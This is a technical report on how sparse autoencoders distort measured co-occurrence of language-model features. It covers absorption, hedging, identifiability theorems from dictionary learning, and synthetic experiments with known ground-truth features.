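# Estimating how often language-model features truly occur together when sparse autoencoders do the measuring

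## Features, sparse autoencoders and the circle in the measurement

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. For language models, one aim is to identify which properties of a text a model represents as it processes the words, how often each property is present, which ones appear together and which ones imply others. Researchers take most of these counts with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that split a model's internal state into parts that people can often interpret. But training an SAE can merge two properties into one part, or keep one part inactive whenever another is active. The SAE's counts may therefore differ from the true ones, and working out by how much seems to require already knowing the true counts.

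### Activations, features and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, the token's activation. Much of interpretability research assumes that this vector is a sum. Each property that the model represents has a fixed direction in the space of activations, and the activation contains that direction, with a larger or smaller weight, whenever the property is present:

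x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Here x is the activation, M the number of properties, dᵢ the direction of property i, and zᵢ its weight, which is zero when the property is absent. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) state the assumptions behind this equation: a network computes many features from its input, each feature is a single direction, features combine by addition, and only a few are active at once. The last three assumptions make up the linear representation hypothesis.

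The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions. They wrote with one in mind, roughly that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large model would give its own neuron, but warned against becoming attached to any definition too early. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "feature" for any single number in a representation, including the output of one SAE unit. That usage hides the problem at issue, so this report distinguishes features, latents and concepts. A feature is a property that the language model itself represents. A latent is one unit of an SAE. A concept is a property that people define and can label in text, such as "starts with S", and it need not match any one feature or latent.

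A d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these extra directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference, because one active feature then looks like faint activity in others. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five artificial features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. Rarity makes the interference tolerable because overlapping features are then seldom active at once. Co-occurrence therefore affects how a network arranges its features, even before anyone measures them.

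Superposition has also been the standard explanation of why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but that explanation is now in dispute. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that ordinary, mostly fixable issues had misled the field. He gave a preliminary estimate that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, taken separately) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function (quoted in thezvi, *I Can See Everything*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that explaining part of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a model's MLP layers (the blocks that process each token separately) are as sparse a set of units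 as SAE latents. If neurons turn out to be good units, some co-occurrence statistics could come directly from them instead of from SAEs, the main source of published counts for now.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to recover the weights z from the activation x alone. It has two halves. The encoder turns the activation into a long list of latent values f, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, with x for the activation:

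f = σ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's are matrices and the b's are vectors, and training sets both. The function σ turns small or negative values into zeros. A latent fires on a token when its value is above zero, and each latent owns one column of W_dec, the direction that it adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it fires. The full set of these directions is the SAE's dictionary. Training minimises

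loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where the first term is the reconstruction error and S is a penalty on having many or large active latents, with strength λ. Some designs add a further term to rescue latents that never fire. The number of latents is the SAE's width, usually several times the dimension of the activation. The average number that fire on a token is its L0. Designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

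- An L1 SAE uses the sum of the latent values as the penalty S.
- A TopK SAE has no penalty. It keeps the K largest latent values on each token and sets the others to zero.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a threshold of its own and zeroes every value below it.
- A Matryoshka SAE adds up the losses of nested subsets of latents, so that the first few hundred, say, must rebuild the activation by themselves. This pushes general concepts towards the front of the list.

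The loss does not refer to the true features, because nobody has ground-truth labels for the features inside a language model. Researchers instead optimise reconstruction and sparsity as stand-ins. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) explains this and gives an extreme case in which the stand-ins fail. In theory, an SAE of infinite width could reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1. It would score very well on both terms of the loss, but no two latents would ever fire together, even when the true features occurred together.

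Real SAEs are far from that limit, but they always show a milder version of the effect. The firing frequencies of all the latents in an SAE add up to its L0. In a TopK SAE, the experimenter picks that total in advance. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on two models, with L0 ranging from 20 to 1,000. At a given width, the average latent fires fifty times as often at an L0 of 1,000 as at an L0 of 20. Changing the L0 doesn't change the language model, so at most one of these settings can give the right average frequency.

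### The statistics

For any two features i and j, each token in a sample falls into one of four groups: both features fire, only i fires, only j fires, or neither fires. The counts of these groups show how often the features fire together and separately. The example below uses invented numbers for a sample of n = 1,000 tokens, where i is "starts with S" and j is "is the word *short*".

| | j fires | j silent | Total |
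|---|---|---|---|
| i fires | a = 10 | b = 90 | 100 |
| i silent | c = 0 | d = 900 | 900 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

All the statistics at issue follow from this table.

- Firing frequency: P(i) = (a + b)/n = 0.10 and P(j) = (a + c)/n = 0.01.
- Joint frequency: P(i, j) = a/n = 0.01.
- Phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables: φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) = 0.30.
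- Normalised pointwise mutual information: NPMI = log[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] / (−log P(i, j)) = 0.50. It is 1 for features that only ever fire together, 0 for independent ones, and −1 for features that never meet.
- Conditional frequency: P(i | j) = a/(a + c) = 1 and P(j | i) = a/(a + b) = 0.10.

The last of these is the usual sign of hierarchy. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines a parent feature as one that must fire whenever its child fires. In the table, if i is the parent and j the child, this means c = 0 and hence P(i | j) = 1, while P(j | i) stays low. The same ratio computed for latents is the activation coverage of one latent by another.

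The measures can give very different values for the same pair. The implication in the table is perfect, yet φ is only 0.30, the highest value possible for features with frequencies of 0.10 and 0.01. φ can reach 1 only when both features have the same frequency. Conditional frequency, by contrast, can overstate a relationship. A feature that fires on 95% of tokens will cover about 95% of the firings of any unrelated feature, so it will look like the parent of nearly every other feature. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) preferred NPMI partly because far more of their latent pairs had a high conditional frequency than a high NPMI, which made it hard to set a useful cut-off. Li and colleagues compared φ with four other measures. One of them, the simple matching coefficient (a + d)/n, is 0.91 for the pair in the table, almost all of it from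 tokens on which neither feature fires. The Jaccard similarity, a/(a + b + c), is 0.10.

The unit of counting matters as much as the formula. Li and colleagues counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired within the same 256-token block, with firing defined as a value above 1. Jiang and colleagues took each latent's maximum over a whole document and then checked which latents were present. If two features each fire independently on 1% of tokens, each will appear in about 92% of 256-token blocks. They will fire together on one token in 10,000, but both will appear in about 85% of blocks. Features that never fire on the same token, such as those for two different words, can still correlate strongly across documents because both belong to the same topic. A co-occurrence figure is therefore hard to interpret without its window and threshold.

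### Three things called co-occurrence

So far the table has taken for granted that someone can see whether i and j fire. Depending on who is looking, and at what, the counts in it may refer to three different events:

1. Two concepts are present in the text.
2. The model represents two features at once.
3. Two latents of an SAE fire together.

Only the third is easy to observe at scale. People or another language model can label the first, concept by concept. Most claims about a model's internal structure concern the second, which nobody observes directly. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) points out that an encoder infers the latent values from the activation, and that the encoder's form affects the values it infers. How often two latents fire together depends on the encoder's scores and on the function σ that cuts them off.

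An example from Chanin and colleagues shows the difference between the three events. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using a ready-made SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.81. Latent 1085 fires on variants of the word "short". On the token "short", both concepts are present in the text, but latent 1085 fires and latent 6510 does not.

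To find out which latents the model relied on, Chanin and colleagues gave it prompts that make it name a token's first letter, then set individual latents to zero. For "short", the answer depended most on latent 1085. They had identified the first-letter latents by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, for each letter. The probe for S finds the direction in activation space that best separates S-words from others. Latent 1085 has a component along this direction only about a fifth as large as that of latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. After they removed that component from latent 1085, zeroing the rest no longer had a significant effect. The information "starts with S" was therefore present in the activation, the model was using it, and it reached the reconstruction through the "short" latent. Absorption is this failure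 of a general latent to fire where a more specific one carries its direction.

The experiment is strong evidence that the model contains the information, but weaker evidence that it has two separate features. The model might have a single "short" feature whose direction happens to point partly towards the other S-words, in which case the SAE's output was correct. Two features is the more natural interpretation because the same direction serves for S-words in general, but the latents alone cannot show which interpretation is right.

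Among latent pairs that co-occurred in documents, Jiang and colleagues also found some that fired mostly on the same token or on neighbouring ones. In some of these pairs, both latents referred to the same concept but had different, poor labels. In others, a rarer token activated both latents. Counting such pairs gives a high correlation between two concepts when the text may contain only one.

### The circle

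An imperfect instrument is no disaster if its errors are known. A hospital can estimate how common a disease is with a test that sometimes errs, because it can measure the error rates on patients whose condition it has established by other means. With SAEs the corresponding correction runs into a circle:

1. Latents do not fire exactly when the true features do, so their counts need correcting.
2. To correct the counts, one must know the errors: how often a latent misses its feature, how often it fires without it, and how both rates change with whatever other features are present.
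3. These errors depend on how the true features co-occur, because the SAE took its shape from activations in which they co-occur in just that way.
4. How the true features co-occur is what the counts were supposed to reveal.

Let p be the vector of true probabilities for every combination of features, and q the vector of observed probabilities for every combination of latents. Let E be the error matrix, whose entries are the probabilities of each latent combination given each feature combination. Then q = E p. If E were known, one could try to solve for p. But training makes E depend on p, as well as on the autoencoder's width and sparsity setting and the features' directions and strengths, so the equation becomes q = E(p) p.

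The argument depends most on its third step, which several papers support. Chanin and colleagues trace absorption to hierarchy. When one feature implies another, an SAE can use one fewer active latent by folding the parent into the child. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe a different error, hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features into one latent. Costa and Tolooshams study a simplified SAE that has no bias terms and whose encoder and decoder share the same unit-length directions. They show that training pushes the directions of latents that fire together towards right angles, but has no such effect on latents that never fire together. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which two features always occur together in the data and no method of this kind can separate them.

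A latent can score well on ordinary accuracy measures and still give a badly wrong estimate of co-occurrence. In the table's example, if the "starts with S" latent works perfectly except on the word "short", where absorption silences it, it fires on 90 tokens instead of 100. It has no false alarms and catches 90% of cases, for an excellent F1 of about 0.95. But the joint count falls from 10 to 0, the conditional frequency P(i | j) from 1 to 0, NPMI from 0.50 to −1, and φ from 0.30 to −0.03. The two features appear never to occur together, even though every "short" token starts with S. This happens because all the latent's errors fall on the tokens where both features are present.

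The same latent counts would also arise if the model had two features that never occur together, one active on 90 tokens and the other on 10, and the SAE reported both without error. No formula applied to the counts alone can distinguish the two cases, so guessing p, working out the resulting q and adjusting the guess until it fits would not be enough either. The decoder offers further evidence, since an absorbing latent carries part of its parent's direction. This evidence is fallible because unrelated features also overlap somewhat under superposition.

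### Who needs the true statistics

Designers of artificial tests for SAEs have the most direct need for estimates of true co-occurrence. Such a test builds activations out of features that the experimenter has chosen, which gives ground truth for every firing, but the experimenter must also choose how often the features fire and co-occur. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, whose SynthSAEBench is a large test of this kind, concede that they do not know how to set the number of features, the level of correlation or the degree of hierarchy, because they lack ground truth about real models. Tests built from text have the same problem. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes 382,459 generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. The experimenters raised the correlation between, for example, positive sentiment and science by repeating sentences that had both. They could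 vary the correlation at will, but how much a good or bad score matters depends on which setting resembles a language model's ordinary training data.

The other group is everyone who treats correlations between latents as facts about a model or its data. Li and colleagues group latents that tend to fire in the same stretch of text and compare the groups with how the latents' directions are arranged, as evidence of how a model organises its concepts. Jiang and colleagues use latents to search text collections for unexpected associations, and report that in a set of internet comments, latents for offensive language co-occur with latents for race, gender and religion. They checked such pairs by having a language model relabel the comments, but this can only test pairs already found through the latents, so it misses any association that absorption has erased from the counts.

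## What theory says activations alone can reveal

This circularity would not matter if activations alone determined the features. A good enough algorithm could then recover the dictionary and every firing, and researchers could count co-occurrences without knowing anything about them in advance. Mathematicians have long studied this problem, which they call dictionary learning. They have proved that activations can determine the features, but only under assumptions, several of which are about co-occurrence.

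### Many dictionaries, the same activations

In matrix form, the weighted sum that makes up an activation is x = Dz, where the M feature directions are the columns of D and d is the dimension of the activation. Now take any invertible M × M matrix T. Because TT⁻¹ is the identity,

x = Dz = (DT)(T⁻¹z)

If a dictionary D with weights z produces the activations Dz, then for any invertible matrix T, the dictionary DT with weights T⁻¹z produces exactly the same activations, so more data cannot distinguish them. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that recovering the features requires a further rule for choosing among the dictionaries and weights that fit the activations.

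The usual rule is that z must be sparse, often with no negative weights. Most choices of T turn a sparse z into a dense one, so this excludes nearly all the alternatives. The features can still be reordered and their directions rescaled, but neither changes which features fire together. "Unique" below therefore means unique apart from order and scale.

### What covariances can fix

Co-occurrence shows up in the data as covariance, so a natural first attempt is to work back from the covariances of the activations. Subtracting the averages from x = Dz gives x − E[x] = D(z − E[z]). Multiplying each side by its own transpose and averaging over tokens gives

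Cov(x) = D Cov(z) Dᵀ

Suppose D is known and its columns are linearly independent, which requires M ≤ d. Then the matrix D⁺ = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ is a left inverse of D, and Cov(z) = D⁺ Cov(x) (D⁺)ᵀ. In this case we could count the firings directly, without using covariances, because D⁺x gives the weights on every token.

In superposition M exceeds d and D⁺ does not exist. Pythia-160M, a small open language model, has activations of 768 dimensions. Their covariance matrix is symmetric, so it holds 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 distinct numbers. If the model had 16,384 features, Cov(z) would hold 16,384 × 16,385 / 2 = 134,225,920. That leaves about 455 unknowns for each equation, even if D is known exactly. Three-way and higher statistics don't help, because the number of unknowns grows faster than the number of equations. Assuming that all features are uncorrelated would leave only 16,384 variances to find,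 which is few enough, but it would also fix in advance the correlations we want to measure.

A single activation can be more informative than the covariances. If only a few features are active on a token, there may be only one small set of directions that adds up to its activation. The recovery theorems build on this.

### Two dictionaries for one hierarchy

Sparsity can also pick the wrong answer. Take a parent feature f1 and a child f2, with directions at right angles and a weight of 1 whenever they fire. The parent fires alone on 30% of tokens and together with the child on 10%. The child never fires alone, and on the other 60% of tokens neither fires. The activations are therefore f1, f1 + f2 or zero. A dictionary with the two directions f1 and f1 + f2 rebuilds all of them perfectly, but gives very different statistics:

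| | Dictionary {f1, f2} | Dictionary {f1, f1 + f2} |
|---|---|---|
| Weights when only the parent is present | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Weights when both are present | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Firing frequencies | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.1 |
| Joint frequency | 0.1 | 0 |
| Share of the second unit's firings on which the first also fires | 1 | 0 |
| Phi coefficient | +0.41 | −0.22 |
| L0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average L1 cost with unit-length directions | 0.50 | 0.44 |

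Because f1 + f2 has length √2, its unit-length version needs a weight of √2 instead of 1, so the L1 penalty in the last row is 0.3 + 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.44. The second dictionary would have the lower penalty even if f1 and f2 were not at right angles, because the sum of two distinct unit vectors is always shorter than 2.

The activations are identical whether the model has a parent feature and a child feature or two mutually exclusive features. In both cases, an SAE that minimises its loss will learn two units that never fire together.

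The tie is exact only because the child never fires alone. A token with just the child would need the weights (−1, 1) in the second dictionary, and standard SAEs do not allow negative weights. A few such tokens may still not give the true dictionary the lower loss, because an SAE trades reconstruction against sparsity. With a penalty strength λ of 0.1 in the L1 loss, the second dictionary has the lower loss as long as the child fires alone on less than about 1.2% of tokens, roughly a tenth of all its firings. An SAE can therefore learn the wrong dictionary even when the hierarchy is only approximate.

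Even independent features can look negatively correlated if the SAE has spare latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a "red triangle" latent replacing separate latents for "red" and "triangle", which can lower L0 at the same reconstruction loss. If the two features fire independently on 10% of tokens each, their true φ is 0. If the SAE adds a third latent for the combination, the original two latents never fire together, and their φ falls to about −0.10.

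### Conditions for recovery

It helps to separate two problems, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues do: finding the weights when the dictionary is known, and finding the dictionary itself.

The spark of a dictionary D is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Let k be the largest number of features active on any token. If D is known and spark(D) > 2k, no two different codes with at most k active features can give the same activation. Two such codes differ in at most 2k places, so if they gave the same activation, their difference would be a linear dependence among at most 2k columns. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so the condition can hold only for k ≤ d/2, or at most 384 active features in 768 dimensions. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) note in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every matrix meets the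 condition when d ≥ 2k. Verifying it for a given matrix is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

An easier check uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. A set of s unit-length directions is linearly independent if μ(s − 1) < 1. Uniqueness requires every set of 2k directions to be independent, so the condition is μ(2k − 1) < 1. (*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) prints k in place of 2k, which is too weak because for k = 1 it would allow two identical directions.) By the Welch bound, 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least about 0.035, so the condition can guarantee uniqueness for at most 14 active features. The SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained all had more than 14 latents active on an average token.

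The restricted isometry property is less demanding. It requires D to roughly preserve the length of every code with at most 2k active features. Random directions have this property with high probability once d reaches about k ln(M/k), up to a constant factor. For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues put this at about 920 dimensions, so language models may have enough dimensions for sparse codes to be unique. But the guarantee applies to an algorithm that solves a new optimisation problem for every token, whereas an SAE's encoder makes a single pass with weights fitted to the feature combinations in its training data.

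#### When the dictionary is unknown

To find the dictionary, the data must contain varied combinations of active features. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the dictionary D and the codes are unique, with probability one, if D satisfies the spark condition and the data contain k + 1 random samples from every possible set of k features. These include sets that contain the child feature but not its parent. With 16,384 features and only three active per token, this amounts to about 2.9 trillion tokens. That much data is sufficient but not necessary, though the figure shows how far the theorem is from practice.

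Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires far fewer combinations. It uses a family of k-feature sets in which every feature appears in the same number of sets, and the sets containing a given feature share only that feature (the "singleton intersection property"). The feature directions in the union of any two sets must be linearly independent, and each set must occur in many samples with varied weights. Under these conditions, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data from k-sparse codes matches the original, with an error proportional to the noise.

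A strict hierarchy breaks the singleton intersection property, because every set that contains the child also contains the parent. This is more than a technicality of the proof. Replace the child's direction f2 by f2 + c·f1, for some number c, and reduce the parent's weight from z₁ to z₁ − c·z₂. Then

(z₁ − c·z₂)f1 + z₂(f2 + c·f1) = z₁f1 + z₂f2

so every activation stays the same and no token needs an extra active feature. The child's direction is undetermined, however much data there is.

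Varied weights do help recover which features fire. Suppose both weights range independently from 1 to 2. The dictionary {f1, f1 + f2} now fails on some tokens, since a parent at 1 and a child at 2 would need a weight of −1 on f1. Smaller tilts, up to c = 0.5, still reconstruct every token without negative weights and lower the L1 penalty. The parent keeps firing alongside the child, except at c = 0.5 when the parent's weight is exactly 1 and the child's is exactly 2. The co-occurrence count can therefore be right even though the child's learned direction is wrong.

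#### An explicit limit on co-occurrence

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, state the requirement on co-occurrence as a number. In the notation used here, with M features, their conditions are:

- Each token has at most s active features, where s stays constant as M grows.
- Each feature has a substantial average weight on the tokens where it fires.
- The quantity ρ₂, the highest conditional frequency P(j | i) among all pairs of different features, is far below 1/√M.
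- The cosine between any two directions goes to zero as M grows.

Under these conditions the features are provably identifiable, up to small errors and the splitting of one feature into several. In a test with 256 artificial features in 48 dimensions, three of them active on each data point, recovery dropped sharply as ρ₂ approached 1/√256, or about 0.06.

For 16,384 features the limit is 1/128, just under 0.8%. A parent feature always fires when its child does, so P(parent | child) = 1, which is 128 times the limit. The limit also rules out common features, even if they are unrelated to the others. A feature that fires on 5% of tokens, independently of everything else, also fires on 5% of every other feature's tokens.

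The theorem also compares the true features only with alternatives that meet the same conditions. Neither dictionary in the two-dictionary example meets them. The dictionary {f1, f2} violates the limit on co-occurrence, and the directions f1 and f1 + f2 are too similar, with a cosine of 0.71. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which dictionary is correct in this example, which is the most important case for this report.

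Chen and colleagues then prove that a simplified version of their training method finds all the features. This proof also requires random directions, a wide enough SAE and features of broadly similar frequency. Frequency is again something researchers would like to measure.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study an SAE with shared encoder and decoder weights and no sparsity penalty, and assume that features fire independently. They prove full recovery only in the limit where each feature's chance of being active goes to zero, so the guarantee applies only when features almost never co-occur. At higher firing rates, the SAE can miss joint firings. In one of their examples, two features with opposite directions are active at 1.0 and 0.8, and the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. Their theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive overlap.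 At most 2d directions can satisfy this in d dimensions, which is 1,536 when d is 768, so the theorem could not cover 16,384 features.

### Optimal and trained dictionaries

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) studies what an SAE-like method will return when the conditions fail. He derives a test that every optimum of the L1 problem must pass, with no assumptions about how the data arose. Let θ be the angle between the directions of two units i and j, and let m be the average weight of j. Then −cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest values of (zⱼ − m)/m on the tokens where i is inactive.

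If j fires only when i does, then zⱼ = 0 whenever i is silent, and the ratio is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two units would have to share one direction. An optimal L1 dictionary therefore contains no perfect implications between distinct units, even if the language model does. The pair {f1, f1 + f2} satisfies the condition because each unit sometimes fires while the other is silent.

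Dorrell applied the pairwise test to an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of web text used in training. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on code. On French text, for instance, a latent for French loan words fired every time a latent for words like "as" fired. The absence of strict hierarchies among latents therefore comes partly from fitting the SAE to one body of text, and is poor evidence that the model has none. The theory covers ideal L1 dictionaries and ignores the encoder, so it may not apply to other designs.

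Two further results support the same conclusion. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchical concepts produce absorption patterns at partial minima of the training loss, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for a different error, in which one latent for the family replaces the latents for its members. It derives a sparsity penalty threshold of λ_c = α²k/(k − 1), where k is here the number of active children and α is the size of what distinguishes them from the parent. The formula is consistent with a simple tradeoff in which replacing the children's latents with one saves k − 1 active latents, each penalized by λ, but adds an error of α² per child. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.28 for ten, so a weaker penalty is enough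 to remove siblings from the counts when more of them occur together.

Trained SAEs may not reach the optimum. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) built activations from 256 features in 64 dimensions and made some features fire only when a parent feature fired. For such a nested pair, theory predicts that an optimal SAE has a merged direction such as f1 + f2. None of 200 trained SAEs had one or recovered the whole dictionary. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones and most of their directions were wrong. The results changed little when every feature belonged to a nested pair.

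This limits what the two-dictionary example can predict, because the example shows which solution has the lower loss but not whether training reaches it. Firings that dense would also give wrong co-occurrences. The test was hard, with up to eight features active on an average sample, a plain L1 design and no mechanism for reviving inactive latents.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues trace the difficulty to the dictionary an SAE learns. When they gave a per-token solver the true dictionary of their artificial data, it recovered the features almost perfectly, even in combinations absent from training. The solver still fell short when it used an SAE's learned dictionary, so a better encoder alone will not fix the co-occurrence counts.

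### Checking the conditions in a real model

We can easily show that some of the conditions fail, even without an SAE. For example, every token "short" starts with S, so if a model represents both properties as features, ρ₂ is 1, which violates the limit in Chen and colleagues. Showing that the conditions hold is much harder, because they concern the true D and z.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) gives some theoretical support for the spark condition. It studies networks trained to classify inputs whose labels depend on sparse underlying variables. If they do so through a compressed measurement that satisfies the spark condition, and the activations have enough dimensions for it, the optimal network also satisfies the condition. Researchers could then assume the condition without checking it. With too few dimensions, however, the optimal representation is generally nonlinear,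 and even x = Dz fails. Researchers would also still have to find the dictionary and meet the requirements on variety for doing so.

Researchers could instead check a proposed solution. Garfinkle and Hillar point out that if a learned dictionary and its codes satisfy the assumptions of their theorem, the solution is unique up to noise. But this check depends on k, the maximum number of units assumed to be active on any token. In the two-dictionary example, the codes for {f1, f1 + f2} never have more than one active unit, so with k = 1 they satisfy every assumption and pass the check as the only solution. The true codes have two active features on some tokens, so setting k = 1 excludes them. Choosing k correctly requires already knowing how many features fire together.

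In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) give conditions that are easier to measure. They first prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders using the same dictionary can reconstruct equally well while different latents fire, so SAEs that agree on directions can still disagree on co-occurrence. They then prove that two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both reconstruct well, roughly preserve the lengths of codes built from the combinations of latents they use, and have sufficiently varied codes. While formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean, they found their original assumption about varied weights too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

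In words, Nelson and colleagues' condition on combinations is that no two latents always co-occur. The formal version is stricter, because it requires two independently drawn codes to sometimes share latent i and nothing else. This is impossible if i never fires without its parent. Anyone can test the condition, since it applies to the SAE's own codes. However, absorption helps an SAE pass, because the parent latent no longer fires whenever i does. Nelson and colleagues say that meeting their conditions does not show that an SAE has found the true features. The theorem instead supports agreement between training runs.

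The two dictionaries still differ in one measurable way, the angle between their features. In the first, f1 and f2 are orthogonal, while in the second, f1 and f1 + f2 have a cosine of 0.71. Someone who knew that the model's feature directions were nearly orthogonal could reject the second dictionary without any co-occurrence statistics. But related features may well have overlapping directions, and then the same rule would reject a correct dictionary. The activations in this example are not enough to determine whether the model's features overlap in this way.

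## How SAEs change co-occurrence in small experiments with known features

Small experiments can show which dictionary an SAE learns. The experimenter builds activations from a few chosen features and trains an SAE on them, so every error is visible. Most of these experiments use two to 50 features that are at right angles to one another and similar in strength. They can show that a distortion exists and whether it raises or lowers the co-occurrence counts, but not how large it is in a language model.

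### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues made activations in 50 dimensions from four features, one that fired on 25% of samples and three that fired on 5% each. When the features fired independently, an L1 SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then let one of the rare features (the child) fire only when the common one (the parent) did. The latents for the two unrelated features stayed correct. The parent's latent kept the right decoder direction but no longer fired when the child was present, and the child's latent added both directions. The SAE had learned the wrong dictionary from the two-dictionary example. The true φ between parent and child is 0.40, but the φ between their latents is −0.11, and the parent seems to fire on 20% of samples instead of 25%.

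A short proof in the same paper explains the pull. With f1 and f2 again the directions of parent and child, let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent's latent reads the direction f1 − δf2, and the child's latent writes the direction f2 + δf1. On a token with both features, the parent's latent has the value 1 − δ and the child's has the value 1, so the output is

(1 − δ)f1 + (f2 + δf1) = f1 + f2

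The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the L1 penalty falls steadily as δ rises, so every step towards absorption lowers the loss.

The counts change only when δ reaches 1. With the frequencies of the two-dictionary example, φ stays at its true value of 0.41 for any δ below 1, because the parent's latent is still above zero when the child is present. At δ = 1, φ drops to −0.22.

#### Partial absorption

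Absorption is incomplete when the parent feature varies in strength, as features in a language model probably do. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength, its latent still fired weakly alongside the child if the parent was strong enough. The latent's value was 0.22 at a parent strength of 1, 0.12 at 0.90, and zero at 0.75. Whether these tokens count as co-occurrences depends on the threshold. A threshold of zero misses only the cases where the parent is weaker, such as 0.75, while a threshold of 0.5 misses all three, even though the latent has a value of 1 when a full-strength parent fires alone.

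Suppose, then, that the parent's latent misses a share m of the tokens on which the child fires. With the same frequencies as before (0.3 alone, 0.1 together), the latents give these statistics:

| Share missed, m | Frequency of the parent's latent | Share of the child's firings that it covers | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 1/4 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
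| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.22 |

When the parent's latent misses two thirds of the child's tokens, a strict hierarchy looks exactly like independence, because the latent fires on a third of the child's tokens and a third of all other tokens. In general, φ reaches zero when 1 − m, the share of the child's tokens on which the parent's latent still fires, equals the parent's frequency on tokens without the child. The correlation therefore disappears at a lower miss rate when the parent is more common. In the earlier example of "starts with S" and "short", where the parent fires on only 10% of tokens, the latent would have to miss about 91% of the child's tokens before φ reached zero.

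Absorption can occur without a strict hierarchy. When Chanin and colleagues let the child fire without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent had a value of 0.67 on joint samples, compared with 1 when the parent fired alone. Counting activations above zero would still give the right co-occurrence here, although the activation strengths would be wrong. They also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of samples. The stated frequencies in that experiment imply that an average of 2.14 of the 12 features were active per sample, but the SAE allowed an average of only two active latents. The result may therefore partly reflect an L0 that was too low, a problem discussed later in this section.

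#### Absorption rates in real SAEs

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in language models by looking for tokens on which a probe identified the first letter correctly but none of the main latents for that letter fired. They counted such a token as absorbed if one other latent pointed partly along the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe got right. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. They think the measured rate is probably too low, because it misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction.

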